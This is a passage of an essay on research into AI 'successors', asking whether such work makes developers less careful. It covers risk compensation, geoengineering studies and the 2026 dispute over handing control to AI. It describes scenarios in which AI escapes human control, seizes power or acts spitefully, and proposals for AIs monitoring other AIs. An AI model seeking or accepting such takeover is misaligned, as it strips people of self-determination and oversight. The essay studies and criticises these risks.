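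The model assumes a single company that can always gain from more capability, and both assumptions matter. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model with several competing developers. A safety improvement can raise total risk in that model too, but only under restrictive assumptions that its designers think are highly unlikely to hold in practice. They expect more risk compensation where a new technology harms outsiders and is unregulated, which fairly describes much AI development.

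### Is there any caution to lose?

Making an activity safer can only make people less careful if they were giving up some benefit to stay safe. A pilot who flew as recklessly as possible would save her passengers a few minutes at most, so safer planes give her little reason to take more risks. A racing driver, by contrast, may win the race by going slightly faster. Trammell thinks this helps explain why studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, have found especially strong evidence of risk compensation.

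The evidence from ordinary roads is more mixed. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out the car-safety improvements of the time by driving more dangerously. Many other studies, including some follow-ups to his, have found little or no such effect. Trammell gives two reasons not to dismiss the effect. If governments banned seat belts and fitted steering wheels with metal spikes pointing at the driver's chest, people would drive more carefully. Real drivers may also take years to notice that their cars have become safer, so a study could miss the change in their driving. Both points are reasonable, but the spike example shows only that very large changes in danger affect behaviour, and almost any failure to find an effect could be explained by assuming a long enough delay.

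AI companies seem closer to racing drivers than to pilots, since a slightly better model can take customers from a rival. But one commenter doubted they were showing any "meaningful restraint". If a company is already going as fast as it can, a comforting essay can't make it go faster. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but thought there was a good chance this would change.

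By late 2026 there were signs of such a change, at least in what companies said. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the improvement of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The moral hazard charge is weakest against an industry that is already reckless. It becomes more serious if companies slow down, because someone could then persuade them to shorten the delay.

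### Hearing about a plan B for the climate

The closest thing to a direct test comes from climate policy. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Its critics fear that people who hear about it will lose interest in cutting emissions. As with successor research, the worry is that a fallback weakens support for the main plan. Several teams have tested whether hearing about geoengineering has this effect.

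In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,509 Americans. They randomly assigned each person to read about cutting emissions, geoengineering, both or neither. The text on geoengineering covered its risks as well as its benefits. Everyone then rated eight climate policies, including a carbon tax and more nuclear power.

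Neither message had a statistically significant effect on average support for the policies, and all the estimates were slightly positive. Even together, the two messages raised support by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance.

The text on geoengineering did change some beliefs. People who read it were less confident that technology would solve global warming without large cuts in emissions, by about 0.14 standard deviations. They also believed more strongly, by about 0.2 standard deviations, that failing to cut emissions now would force people to use unproven and harmful technologies later. Researchers call this the "clarion call" effect. When people learn that scientists are seriously considering spraying acid into the sky, they may conclude that the problem is worse than they thought.

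People can support a policy in a survey without giving anything up, so other researchers have measured behaviour. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) report an experiment with 2,284 Americans. They measured donations of real money to climate charities and clicks on climate petitions, as well as support for a carbon tax and intentions to cut emissions. They found no significant moral hazard, and a further statistical test gave evidence that any effect was negligible. In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect*, Merk and Wagner report a Facebook experiment with about 340,000 people. Mentioning geoengineering mostly did not change people's willingness to support a large environmental charity. The exceptions involved extreme messengers and extreme framings.

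Some earlier studies did find effects, in both directions. Antoan and colleagues report that in a 2019 study by Raimi and colleagues, a very optimistic description of geoengineering, suggesting that "we wouldn't have to do much more", reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions. A more moderate description had no such effect. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found in 2017 that learning about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air could lower support for cutting emissions by making climate change seem less threatening.

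In the other direction, Merk and colleagues found in 2016 that Germans would pay more for carbon offsets after reading about geoengineering, and Cherry and colleagues found in 2021 that such information made Americans more likely to support a carbon tax. Antoan and colleagues are wary of both results because the main analyses adjusted for things measured after people had read the information, which can undo the benefit of assigning people at random.

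In 2022, Andrews and colleagues ran games in which participants played for money. Players in the role of policymaker expected others to succumb to moral hazard, which discouraged them from using geoengineering. But the researchers found no evidence that participants did succumb. Critics of successor research may be making the same mistake, since we can easily imagine an idea corrupting other people when it hasn't swayed us.

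### From voters to AI developers

The climate experiments are mildly encouraging for successor research because they suggest that a balanced account of a fallback rarely makes people give up on the main plan. The clearest loss of support came from a rosy description of the fallback, which fits the calculation about the developer who thinks a takeover is worth 0.5. A sober paper on AI successors might even alarm people by showing them that serious researchers are preparing for humanity to lose control.

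But the people in these experiments had nothing to gain from believing in geoengineering, whereas a developer may have shares in her company and a launch planned for next month. That gives her a motive to find the fallback reassuring, and Kulveit's account of why people who build AI want comforting ideas suggests she will. Oil executives would be a better comparison, but none of these experiments tested them.

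An AI successor may also appeal to people more than geoengineering does. Putting acid in the sky sounds like a desperate measure even to supporters of geoengineering, whereas an audience in New York applauded Faggella's vision of AI spreading consciousness.

Averages also mean less in a small group. An average effect of zero among 2,500 voters is reassuring because each has only one vote. It would not be reassuring among ten executives if nine had become slightly more careful and the tenth, who ran the company, had become much bolder.

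No published study appears to have measured whether learning about good successors changes how much risk AI developers take, or whether ordinary safety advances do. So far there are only models, arguments and anecdotes. Trammell asked his readers for attempts to estimate risk compensation in fields that involve existential risk, and nobody in the discussion offered one.

One of Trammell's examples counts against singling out successor research. He suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model, may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous AI. Christiano helped invent that technique, so his work on alignment has quite possibly reduced caution more than his essay on successors has.

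*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* makes a related complaint about safety work in general. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The argument is that cautious companies will adopt more outside safety standards than reckless ones, so without strong advocacy and policy work, companies will take up the research unevenly. The reckless companies, which are the most likely to kill everyone, will change the least.

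If the possibility of moral hazard alone were enough to condemn a field, it would condemn much of alignment research too. But alignment research has a larger benefit to weigh against that risk. In the model above, with p at 30%, raising the value of every takeover from 0 to 0.1 is worth as much as cutting the chance of a takeover from 30% to 27%. An alignment researcher who thinks she can cut it further has a better defence than a successor researcher, even if both kinds of work make developers equally complacent.

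### Christiano in November 2026

If thinking about good successors makes people careless, Christiano ought to be one of the first to show it, since he wrote the field's founding essay eight years ago. But in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks he gave in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and called that warning his most important sentence.

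Christiano described a takeover as AIs pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, while anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person facing the American military. He called this "a terrible situation" and thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if nobody did, he said, it would end human self-determination, and people should work incredibly hard to avoid it. He told the audience that current remedies were promising but partial, and that "we may need to slow down or stop development along the current trajectory".

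Christiano was more specific a few days later in an interview with Patel (2026), *We could be 12 months away*. He put the risk of a takeover within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if companies went ahead at full speed. He wanted them to pause progress on algorithms until they could protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Otherwise, if a company stopped for safety's sake, someone might steal its most dangerous model and carry on.

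BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that the board member sees no evidence of a natural slowdown in the next four years, so any slowdown would have to be deliberate.

Christiano also doesn't seem to have changed his mind much since writing his essay on good successors. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is very close to the one he might have described in 2016, two years before the essay. The backup plan he has chosen to work on at the Alignment Research Center, which he leads, is meant to keep AI doing what people want if today's alignment methods fail completely.

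This is good evidence that someone can take the idea of a valuable successor seriously and remain very worried about losing control. It is much weaker evidence about Christiano's readers. He wrote the essay's warnings and presumably keeps them in mind, whereas the charge is mainly about developers who read quickly and want reassurance. Few developers have spent as long as he has thinking about how AI could go wrong. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

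### An experiment on developers

A randomised experiment like the one that could test moral cover could also test whether developers would become less careful, if it measured how much risk they accept instead of what they think of replacement. The participants would be researchers, engineers and managers who work on advanced models, including as many as possible who help decide when to release them. The survey would have to be anonymous, because few people would tell their employer that they had become less worried about an AI takeover.

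The researchers would first record how worried each participant already was about AI. They would then assign people at random to read one of four texts of equal length:

1. A balanced account of successor research, including its doubts and its preference for human control.
2. An optimistic account, which suggests that an AI that took over would probably do something worthwhile with the future.
3. A description of how an AI takeover might happen, with no mention of whether the AI's goals would be valuable.
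4. An article about something unrelated, such as the design of computer chips.

The third text is there because reading about a takeover might make people more careful, whatever they thought of successors. Comparing the balanced account only with the article on chips would not separate that effect from the effect of what the account says about successors. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo used controls for salience and for content in their climate experiment.

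Everyone would then face the same decisions about an imaginary model that is ready for release. The researchers would state a chance that the model will escape human control, varied at random from 0.5% to 20%, and ask whether to launch it. They could use the answers to estimate the highest risk each group would accept. They could also ask how many months of delay people would accept for better safeguards, and how they would divide a budget between capabilities and alignment. To measure behavior as well as opinions, they could give each participant $50 to keep or donate to alignment research. They would ask what a takeover would be worth only at the end, so that the question didn't influence the decisions.

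If the charge is right, people who read the balanced account should accept more risk than those who read only about a takeover. If only the optimistic account has this effect, the problem is exaggeration. If the work instead serves as a call for caution, readers of the balanced account should be less willing to launch. The researchers should also check whether a few people's answers change greatly, especially among those who can approve a release. They should repeat the survey some months later in case the effect fades or takes time to appear.

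Suppose the highest risk people would accept has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.3 points between two groups, the researchers would need about 140 developers in each, or 560 in all. Recruiting that many would be difficult but possible with the companies' help. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take about 17,000 in each group, which is probably more than the number of people who train advanced models worldwide. So if successor research adds as much as 0.1 to the value of a takeover, this kind of experiment could show whether the loss of caution is large enough to matter. If it adds only 0.01, the research could do more harm than good and no survey would be able to detect it.

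The highest risk a developer says she would accept also differs from the risk her company takes. Her manager may overrule her, a regulator may object, or a rival's launch may lead the company to decide without consulting her.

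## Can outsiders tell a fallback plan from support for replacement? The 2026 dispute over handover

A public argument about "handoverism" began in November 2026 and became a rough test of whether people outside a small field can follow its distinctions. "Handoverism" was a new word for the view that humanity should let AI direct its future, but some people also used it for the view that this will happen whether or not it should.

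The dispute involved at least four positions. Someone who held any of them might say that AI could end up in charge and that this could be all right.

| Position | Which AI would be in charge | Does the person want this? |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | One that people have judged to be aligned | Yes, if it passes the checks |
| Resignation to losing control | Whatever the companies build | No, but sees no way to avoid it |
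| Fallback planning | One that took control after the main plan failed | No, but wants it to be less bad |
| Successionism | Varies, and it need not be aligned | Yes, or doesn't mind |

Successor research belongs in the third row. It is further from handover than it sounds, because it plans for an AI that has escaped, while supporters of handover have in mind an AI that has passed every test.

### The engineer's second choice

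Teslo, a scientist and writer, published her essay on 11 November, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. An engineer had told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but was "still much better" than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. She was struck by how casually he said it.

He ranked something else first, a benevolent AI second and extinction last, which looks like a fallback planner's ranking. But a fallback planner also wants people to work hard for the first choice, and this man thought nobody could now stop superintelligence. An outsider who heard only the ranking couldn't tell whether he was planning for failure or had accepted it.

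Teslo takes care to discuss successionists under a separate heading, with Ginevra Davis as the main example. She adds that Elon Musk seems to have accepted humanity's replacement, since he has called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". That remark is much warmer towards the idea than his earlier tweets.

Most of her essay is about people who want humanity to survive but would let AI decide its direction. She can't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also finds almost no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another.

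She estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the labs think this way, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them, according to *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026). This soon became the best-known number in the dispute. She based it on a few weeks of conversations in and around the labs, so it has the same problems as Andrew Critch's estimate of how many AI professionals accept extinction. As Parekh reports it, the figure covers everyone who holds "some version" of the view, from people who welcome a benevolent superintelligence to people who are resigned to one.

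### What the defenders of handover want

The month before, Scott Alexander had published "Against Against Handover" on his blog. In Parekh's summary, the post distinguishes successionists from handoverists. Successionists think AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even if that means overriding human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety disagrees with them. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds the handoverist view plausible.

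By that definition, a handoverist has to oppose any handover that would be bad for people. This distinguishes handoverists from Sutton and Shiller, and critics who ignore the difference are attacking a view that Alexander rejects.

Alexander describes five very different versions of handover: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state does little except protect people from force and fraud, so an AI in that role would presumably let people run most of their own affairs. Teslo thinks Alexander prefers the fifth version, in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". She doubts anyone could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent.

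She considers the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it in July as a recommendation and not a prediction, and called it the least bad plan they knew of. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」*, a Japanese summary, gives the timetable:

1. In 2029, America and China agree to stop developing new models, and most other countries join them by 2030.
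2. Until 2035, the world holds AI at the level of top human experts. AIs and robots come to do about 85% of the work, and each American receives about $1 million a year from the proceeds.
3. From 2035 to 2039, the limit stays in place while researchers learn how to train honest, altruistic AIs and to verify that they have succeeded.
4. From 2040, if the AIs prove safe, governments relax the limits. Superintelligence follows, and control of infrastructure and the armed forces passes to AI.

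In July, Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* described this as a proposal to pause AI research and didn't mention a handover. By November, Teslo cited it as the leading example of a handover proposal. Both descriptions are accurate, because the plan begins with a pause and ends with a handover. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had told Semafor that they would probably annoy many people through "clumsy framing".

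The defenders of handover have better arguments than their critics usually admit. The essay on handing off to AIs in Forethought's newsletter argues that AIs may be both wiser and more virtuous than people, and that they could keep up with events during an intelligence explosion, when AI is improving itself very quickly and someone has to make hard decisions fast. A human committee that meets weekly might decide far too late.

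Another worry behind the plan is that without a handover, the winners of the race could end up with nearly all wealth and power, even if alignment succeeds. A perfectly obedient superintelligence does whatever its owner says, and its owner might be a dictator or the head of a company. Trusting a fair-minded AI more than that owner does not show contempt for humanity.

Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether people could reverse a handover. Voters could remove a President Claude at the next election if it respected the result, but people who had told an AI to arrange the world as it saw fit could remove it only if it let them. Notes to a Forethought podcast with Bentham's Bulldog list reversibility among the topics, along with several possible forms of handoff, including "de facto handoff through gradual disempowerment of humanity".

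The last item, gradual disempowerment, is awkward for the defenders. Their case depends on people choosing a trustworthy AI after careful checks, but nobody makes that choice when control is lost gradually. If a supporter of handover counts this slow loss of control as one way for it to happen, it is understandable that outsiders connect the two.

### Should, or will?

Dean Ball of OpenAI approached the subject from the other side in the company's essay *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a Harvard lecture. His example resembles the hammer-making firm used to illustrate gradual disempowerment. In it, managers give up control because they would only slow their AIs down. If every company does the same, people live comfortably but are no longer in control.

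The silent consensus is the belief that humanity will inevitably give up its primacy in this way, or at least that it is very hard to imagine anything else that would last. Ball says that some who believe this think it would be a good future, while others are only resigned to it. He also says that a person can sincerely oppose the outcome and still struggle to describe an alternative. He says he opposes the outcome himself and despises the consensus.

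So he separates approval from resignation better than almost anyone else in the dispute. But his example is an unplanned slide, which is a different problem from a proposal to hand over control. A government can reject a proposal, whereas to stop the slide it would have to change what companies gain by delegating.

Ball argues that humans should stay in charge because a person's standing as a citizen has never depended on being the wisest. This works well against the idea that superior judgement entitles AI to rule, but less well against a handoverist who wants people to elect an AI, since citizens with full standing often vote for somebody they think has better judgement than they do. He concedes, both on his blog, Hyperdimensional, and on OpenAI's site, that it is hard to say how humans would stay in control alongside vastly superhuman machines.

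The venture capitalist Bill Gurley was less careful. On 16 November he told his followers that they must learn the word "handoverism", and wrote that many in the AI community believe humanity "should—or inevitably will" hand control of the world to AI. This wording puts people who want a handover in the same group as people who dread one. His post, which Parekh reproduces, had 136,000 views.

Parekh does something similar. He quotes Alexander's distinction between successionism and handoverism, then places everybody on one map, with people resigned to a handover on the left and people who expect billions of AIs to work for humanity on the right. Larry Page and Ginevra Davis appear on the map alongside Alexander, Dario Amodei and the AI 2040 team.

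Gurley's definition causes trouble in the case of Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. In a post on 22 November, reported by the progressive news site Common Dreams, Wang wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He also found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people (quoted in Nash, *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to 'Surrender Human Free Will'*). If thinking that humans will lose control makes someone a handoverist, Wang comes close to being one, even though his post opposes handover.

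Wang's readers don't seem to have been confused. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari treated the post as a warning and repeated their calls to ban superintelligence. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the general argument but noticed that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Wang did say that a future in which everyone has more agency is possible but probably requires the whole industry to leave its default path.

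### What Axios reported and what Amodei denied

On 25 November, Axios reported that executives at other companies were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. Its unnamed sources said the view was that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Critics told Axios that this was a slippery slope to giving up free will. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarised the report as saying that some staff associated with Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought humans "will and should" safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it.

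The phrase "some decision-making power" is broad enough to cover both letting an AI decide how to fix a bug and letting it decide when to go to war. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the framing uncharitable for this reason, and pointed out that he was handing decisions to an AI in his own coding session as he wrote.

Amodei replied the same day. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his post. He said he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that handing governance over to it was a terrible idea. Supporters of autocracy, he wrote, have claimed for thousands of years that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he argued, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for them, and he said the same of government by AI.

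This is a good reply to the defenders of handover, because Amodei grants that AIs might govern better and still objects. It answers Axios less directly. Axios had attributed a belief about some decisions to Anthropic's staff, and the words about free will came from critics describing where that belief might lead. His staff could still hold the belief even if Amodei rejects the outcome those critics described.

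He then addressed the weaker claim, complaining that people confuse government by AI with AI doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought AI would save many lives, but he wanted limits on how independently it builds the next generation of AI, and he thought society might need to slow some uses to protect jobs.

Axios quoted the denial but stood by its reporting in a second story, which Ya Libnan reprinted as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). The story cited people familiar with the company's discussions, who said it was common to believe that AI will take over decisions humans now make. The first story had been about what staff thought humanity should do, whereas this claim was about what they thought would happen, so it would also apply to employees who worried about that outcome.

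Axios's most striking evidence was an old Anthropic slide describing its "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, by Garrison Lovely, attributes the slide to Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan and gives a fuller version, which puts the words about a god in brackets, inside a question about what the company's vision should be in 5, 10 or 15 years. That reads more like a note for discussion than a policy, and it is unclear how a god confined to a box would rule. Still, somebody at the company evidently found the phrase a natural way to describe a good future.

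Nobody in this exchange was neutral, because AI companies by then had good commercial reasons both to deny wanting a handover and to accuse competitors of wanting one. Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before, and that Wednesday they fell below their initial price. Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praised human control without building anything different. According to Yeni Şafak, the rivals privately feared that talk of ceding control would increase political opposition to the whole industry.

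*Types of Handoff to AIs*, an essay for specialists, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, which would have helped in this dispute. People hand over trust when they put AIs in positions where misaligned ones could do terrible damage, for example by letting them automate AI research or integrating them into the armed forces. People hand over decisions when they stop making them themselves. They can hand over trust first, and humans might then govern for a long time only because the AIs happened to be loyal. Amodei's denial is mostly about decisions. His limits on AI building AI are about trust, but they drew much less attention than the sentence about free will.

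Lovely argued instead that no public would vote to build a technology designed to replace its labour, so Amodei's appeal to democracy was hollow whoever ended up governing. This moved the argument from handover to automation, two things Amodei wanted to keep separate. But Lovely also made a distinction that helps the defenders. He said that if robot surgeons became far better than human ones, it might be unethical to let people operate, and individuals could reasonably leave such decisions to machines. He objected to a small group of technologists making that choice for everyone, permanently.

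### Does anyone have another plan?

On 4 December, Mowshowitz said that Amodei's denial matched everything else he had seen Amodei say in public. But he argued that this settled very little, writing in *AI #197* that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He knew of only one plan that avoided a handover or something at least as bad, which was not to build superintelligence. In his view, the companies have no better plan than a handover and know that people don't want one, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that they and their wiser AIs will work something out.

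He considered the alternatives. Jan Leike, a well-known alignment researcher, also said he did not share the silent consensus. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed using aligned AIs to monitor other AIs and keep the misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. But Barak thinks people will quickly lose control if things continue as they are, and his proposal needs a cap on the speed of progress that he doesn't know how to set.

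Mowshowitz may be too quick to rule out arrangements that nobody has yet worked out in detail, since few people had tried until recently. Even so, his argument is a reason to give denials less weight. If a company is building something it can't expect to control, its chief executive's sincere dislike of handover is little evidence of where the company is heading.

The next day, Connor Williams (2026) took the opposite view in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. He thought it was reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He also called handoverism mainstream among effective altruists, who have a lot of influence at the company.

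Williams defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI, which would then have the final say over our future. This is roughly Alexander's fifth version without the condition that the AI be aligned. Williams then cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community "supports handover". But in Parekh's account, that number covers every version of the view, not just the narrow one Williams defines, and includes people who are merely resigned to it. If 35 of every 100 people held some version of the view, but 25 of them were only resigned to it, actual support would be 10%, and fewer still would want the all-powerful AI.

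Less than four weeks later, Williams repeated the number without its qualification, even though he had been writing about handover since October.

### Guilt by association, or fair suspicion?

People in this dispute distinguished handover from successionism fairly well. Teslo drew the distinction, Alexander insisted on it, and Axios did not accuse Anthropic in its story of wanting humans gone. People had much more trouble separating what someone wants from what they expect, and successor research depends on that distinction even more than handover does. Its claims begin with "if humanity loses control", and a reader who overlooks that condition will see only a list of AIs that would make good rulers.

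Alexander's own position suggests how hard it is to keep such conditions in view. He helped write AI 2040, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, and he supports a global pause. But he thinks the pause probably won't happen and that people should prepare for its failure, so he opposes telling companies and their staff to stop unilaterally. Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* criticises this position but accepts that Alexander still wants the pause. Alexander would also let a godlike AI run the world if people ever built one that was truly aligned. A headline can fit only one of these views, although they are consistent because they apply to different circumstances.

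Some suspicion of successor research would be guilt by association. Forethought published both Lukas Finnveden's list of backup traits and the essay in favour of handing off to AIs. Ryan Greenblatt, who suggested the German refusals in Julian Stastny's experiment, is a co-author of AI 2040. But the field is small, and people in it use the same publishers and help with one another's experiments even when they disagree. Finnveden, for example, would much rather have AI that stays under human control.

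The dispute also offers some evidence against the charge of moral cover. If serious writing made rule by AI respectable, we might expect powerful people to become more willing to defend it. But once newspapers covered the subject, executives at three leading companies rejected even the mild version. Their response is little guide to opinion inside the industry, where Ball heard the silent consensus mostly in private. An essay could make the idea respectable to a few thousand engineers even if everyone else still hated it.

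Mowshowitz's argument gives outsiders a better reason for suspicion. Ferry passengers are glad to see lifeboats. But if they learn that the owner knows about a hole in the hull and doesn't know how to fix it, they will reasonably ask whether the lifeboats have become the main plan. Their complaint would be mainly against the owner, but they would also want to know whether the lifeboats' designers work for him, and whether he mentioned the lifeboats when he decided to sail.

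## How the work could be presented without lending support to replacement

People who study AI successors can't make a company careful, but they can make their work harder to misuse through what they put first in their papers, what they call their aim, and which decisions they let their results inform. These choices usually leave the work with fewer readers or make it less useful or less accurate.

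Suppose a team trains some small language models only on games that one player has to lose, and others on a mixture that includes games where both players can gain. Finnveden suggested a comparison like this in Forethought's list of backup plans, to find out when models become spiteful. The team then gives the models new games in which they can sacrifice points to hurt an opponent. The first group does so 20% of the time, and the second 12%. These numbers are invented, but a real team would also have to choose how to describe its results.

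### One finding, two abstracts

The team might write a loose abstract:

> As AI overtakes humanity, we must ask which minds deserve to inherit the future. We show that cooperative training makes AI less spiteful, which brings us closer to a worthy successor. Our method secures a good outcome even if alignment fails, and developers should adopt it before releasing more advanced models.

Or it might write a careful one:

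> If people lose control of advanced AI, a spiteful AI could do even more harm than an indifferent one. We would much rather people kept control, and any takeover would wrong the people it killed or dispossessed. We trained small language models on games in which both players could gain. These models accepted a loss to hurt opponents in 12% of test games, compared with 20% for models trained only on games in which one player had to lose. We did not test larger models or check whether the effect lasts through further training, and we expect it to improve the outcome of a real takeover only slightly, if at all. These results are not evidence that any model is safe to release.

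The careful abstract starts with the condition that people have lost control, because readers tend to hold on to what they learn first. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier experiments in which people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, and later that the closet was empty. Many still mentioned the gas when explaining the fire. An author who leaves the condition until the last paragraph relies on readers to make a similar correction. Putting the condition in the same sentence as the claim also forces anyone who wants to quote the claim alone to cut the sentence.

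In the second sentence, the team states which outcome it prefers. The American Geophysical Union (AGU) did the same in 2024, when it launched an ethical framework for geoengineering research. In *Ethical framework aims to counter risks of geoengineering research*, AGU's president first calls cutting carbon emissions the "most urgent, non-negotiable priority." A full paper could rank more outcomes. Human control might come first, then a takeover by an AI that spares people and does something worthwhile, then extinction, and last an AI that keeps people alive to torment them. The team should add that the first outcome is still possible and deserves most of the effort. Otherwise they will sound like the engineer Teslo met, who had a similar ranking but had given up on his first choice.

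The same sentence includes the claim that a takeover would wrong its victims. This keeps readers from inferring that the takeover would be acceptable because the successor would be valuable. A man who murders his aunt and spends her fortune on a children's hospital is still a murderer. A strict total utilitarian couldn't endorse this sentence, because she thinks enough value would justify the takeover, but she could honestly write that most moral views would condemn the takeover.

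The careful abstract also drops the phrase "worthy successor" and describes the aim as reducing harm, much as Finnveden does with "backup plans" and Stastny with "fail less severely". A company can't easily boast that its model would do less harm if it took over. But this wording doesn't suit every project. Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would produce a good future, and calling that a study of less severe failure would obscure his question. A philosopher in his position could keep the word "valuable" and state the condition in the title.

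The report of the experiment is narrower too. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) lists three ways a summary can overgeneralize a result. It can turn a finding about particular subjects into one about a whole category, put a past result in the present tense, or turn a description into advice. The loose abstract does all three in its claim that cooperative training "makes AI less spiteful" and that developers should adopt it.

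Finally, the team admits that the likely benefit is small. A small benefit can't make up for much lost caution, as the break-even calculation showed, and a developer who knows the benefit is small has less reason to relax. The drawback is that the researchers have to tell their funders the same thing.

### Do readers notice caveats?

A caveat is useless if readers ignore it or journalists remove it. Bott and colleagues asked people to read short science stories, some of which ended with a caveat. A general remark that more research was needed lowered readers' ratings of the scientists' confidence by about 14 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and a caveat that added a specific reason lowered them by about 19. Readers found the stories just as interesting with or without a caveat. In a mock newsroom, caveats did not affect which stories journalism students considered newsworthy.

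The researchers also tried nonsensical caveats, such as an irrelevant fact about brain activity presented as a limitation, and these still lowered the ratings by about 6 points. So readers respond partly to the appearance of caution, and a stock disclaimer could make successor researchers seem responsible without telling anyone which questions the work leaves unanswered. The study also measured how confident the scientists seemed, and readers might have noticed their caution but believed the finding anyway.

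Getting caveats into the news is harder. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial with nine British press offices and 312 press releases about health. For each release, the researchers randomly chose whether to suggest adding a caveat about cause and effect, matching the main claim to the evidence, both, or neither. The press offices could refuse. When the published release had a caveat, about 20% of news stories included one, and when it didn't, none did.

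Matching the main claim to the evidence seems to have worked better. When a release did this, 60% of news headlines also matched the evidence, compared with 32% when it didn't. These comparisons don't prove that the releases caused the difference, since press offices chose what to publish. The differences between the randomly assigned groups were much smaller, at 15% against 10% for caveats and 56% against 52% for headlines. This was partly because many press offices had become more careful without any suggestion from the researchers. Still, the results favour building the condition into the claim over adding a disclaimer.

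The abstract is the best place to do this. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) followed 41 medical trials from the abstract to the news. Of the 17 abstracts that made a treatment sound better than the evidence justified, 16 were followed by press releases and news stories with the same exaggeration. Of the other 24, only three were followed by exaggerated coverage. Researchers who exaggerate in an abstract may also exaggerate to journalists, so the abstract may not be the whole cause.

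*‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* describes a randomised trial in which even cancer researchers judged a treatment more beneficial when the abstract exaggerated its results. They also thought the study was less rigorous, but were more interested in reading the rest of it. A careful abstract may therefore lose some readers, although caveats didn't make news stories less interesting.

Many people will learn about a paper from a chatbot. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of thousands of articles. In six of the eight journals, all of them outside the humanities and social sciences, the claims were stronger in the abstracts than in the discussion sections. An AI that can read only the abstract could therefore sound too sure. Peters and Chin-Yee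 found that chatbot summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain broad generalisations, and that asking for accuracy didn't help. The chatbots they tested date from early 2025 or before, and companies have since replaced them.

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked current models whether anyone had already studied certain questions, which he took from newly accepted papers. When the models said that an earlier paper had fully or almost fully answered a question, they were wrong in 34 of 43 cases. When he had them check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims. If a reader asks whether anyone has shown that an unaligned AI could be a good successor, a model might likewise answer that Christiano mostly has. Authors can make that mistake less likely by saying in the abstract what they haven't shown, and readers can ask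 the model to check the paper itself.

### Disclaimers that say too much

If strong disclaimers protect the field, researchers will be tempted to sign ones they don't believe. Chi Nguyen, for example, has too many doubts about human control to use the careful abstract's second sentence unqualified. She could say that she would most like a wiser humanity in control, and is unsure how much human control is worth without that wisdom. That would give successionists more to quote, but readers could at least trust it. After Amodei denied wanting a handover, Williams replied that he didn't believe him. If researchers all published the same reassuring sentence and one said something different in private, people would have good reason to doubt the rest.

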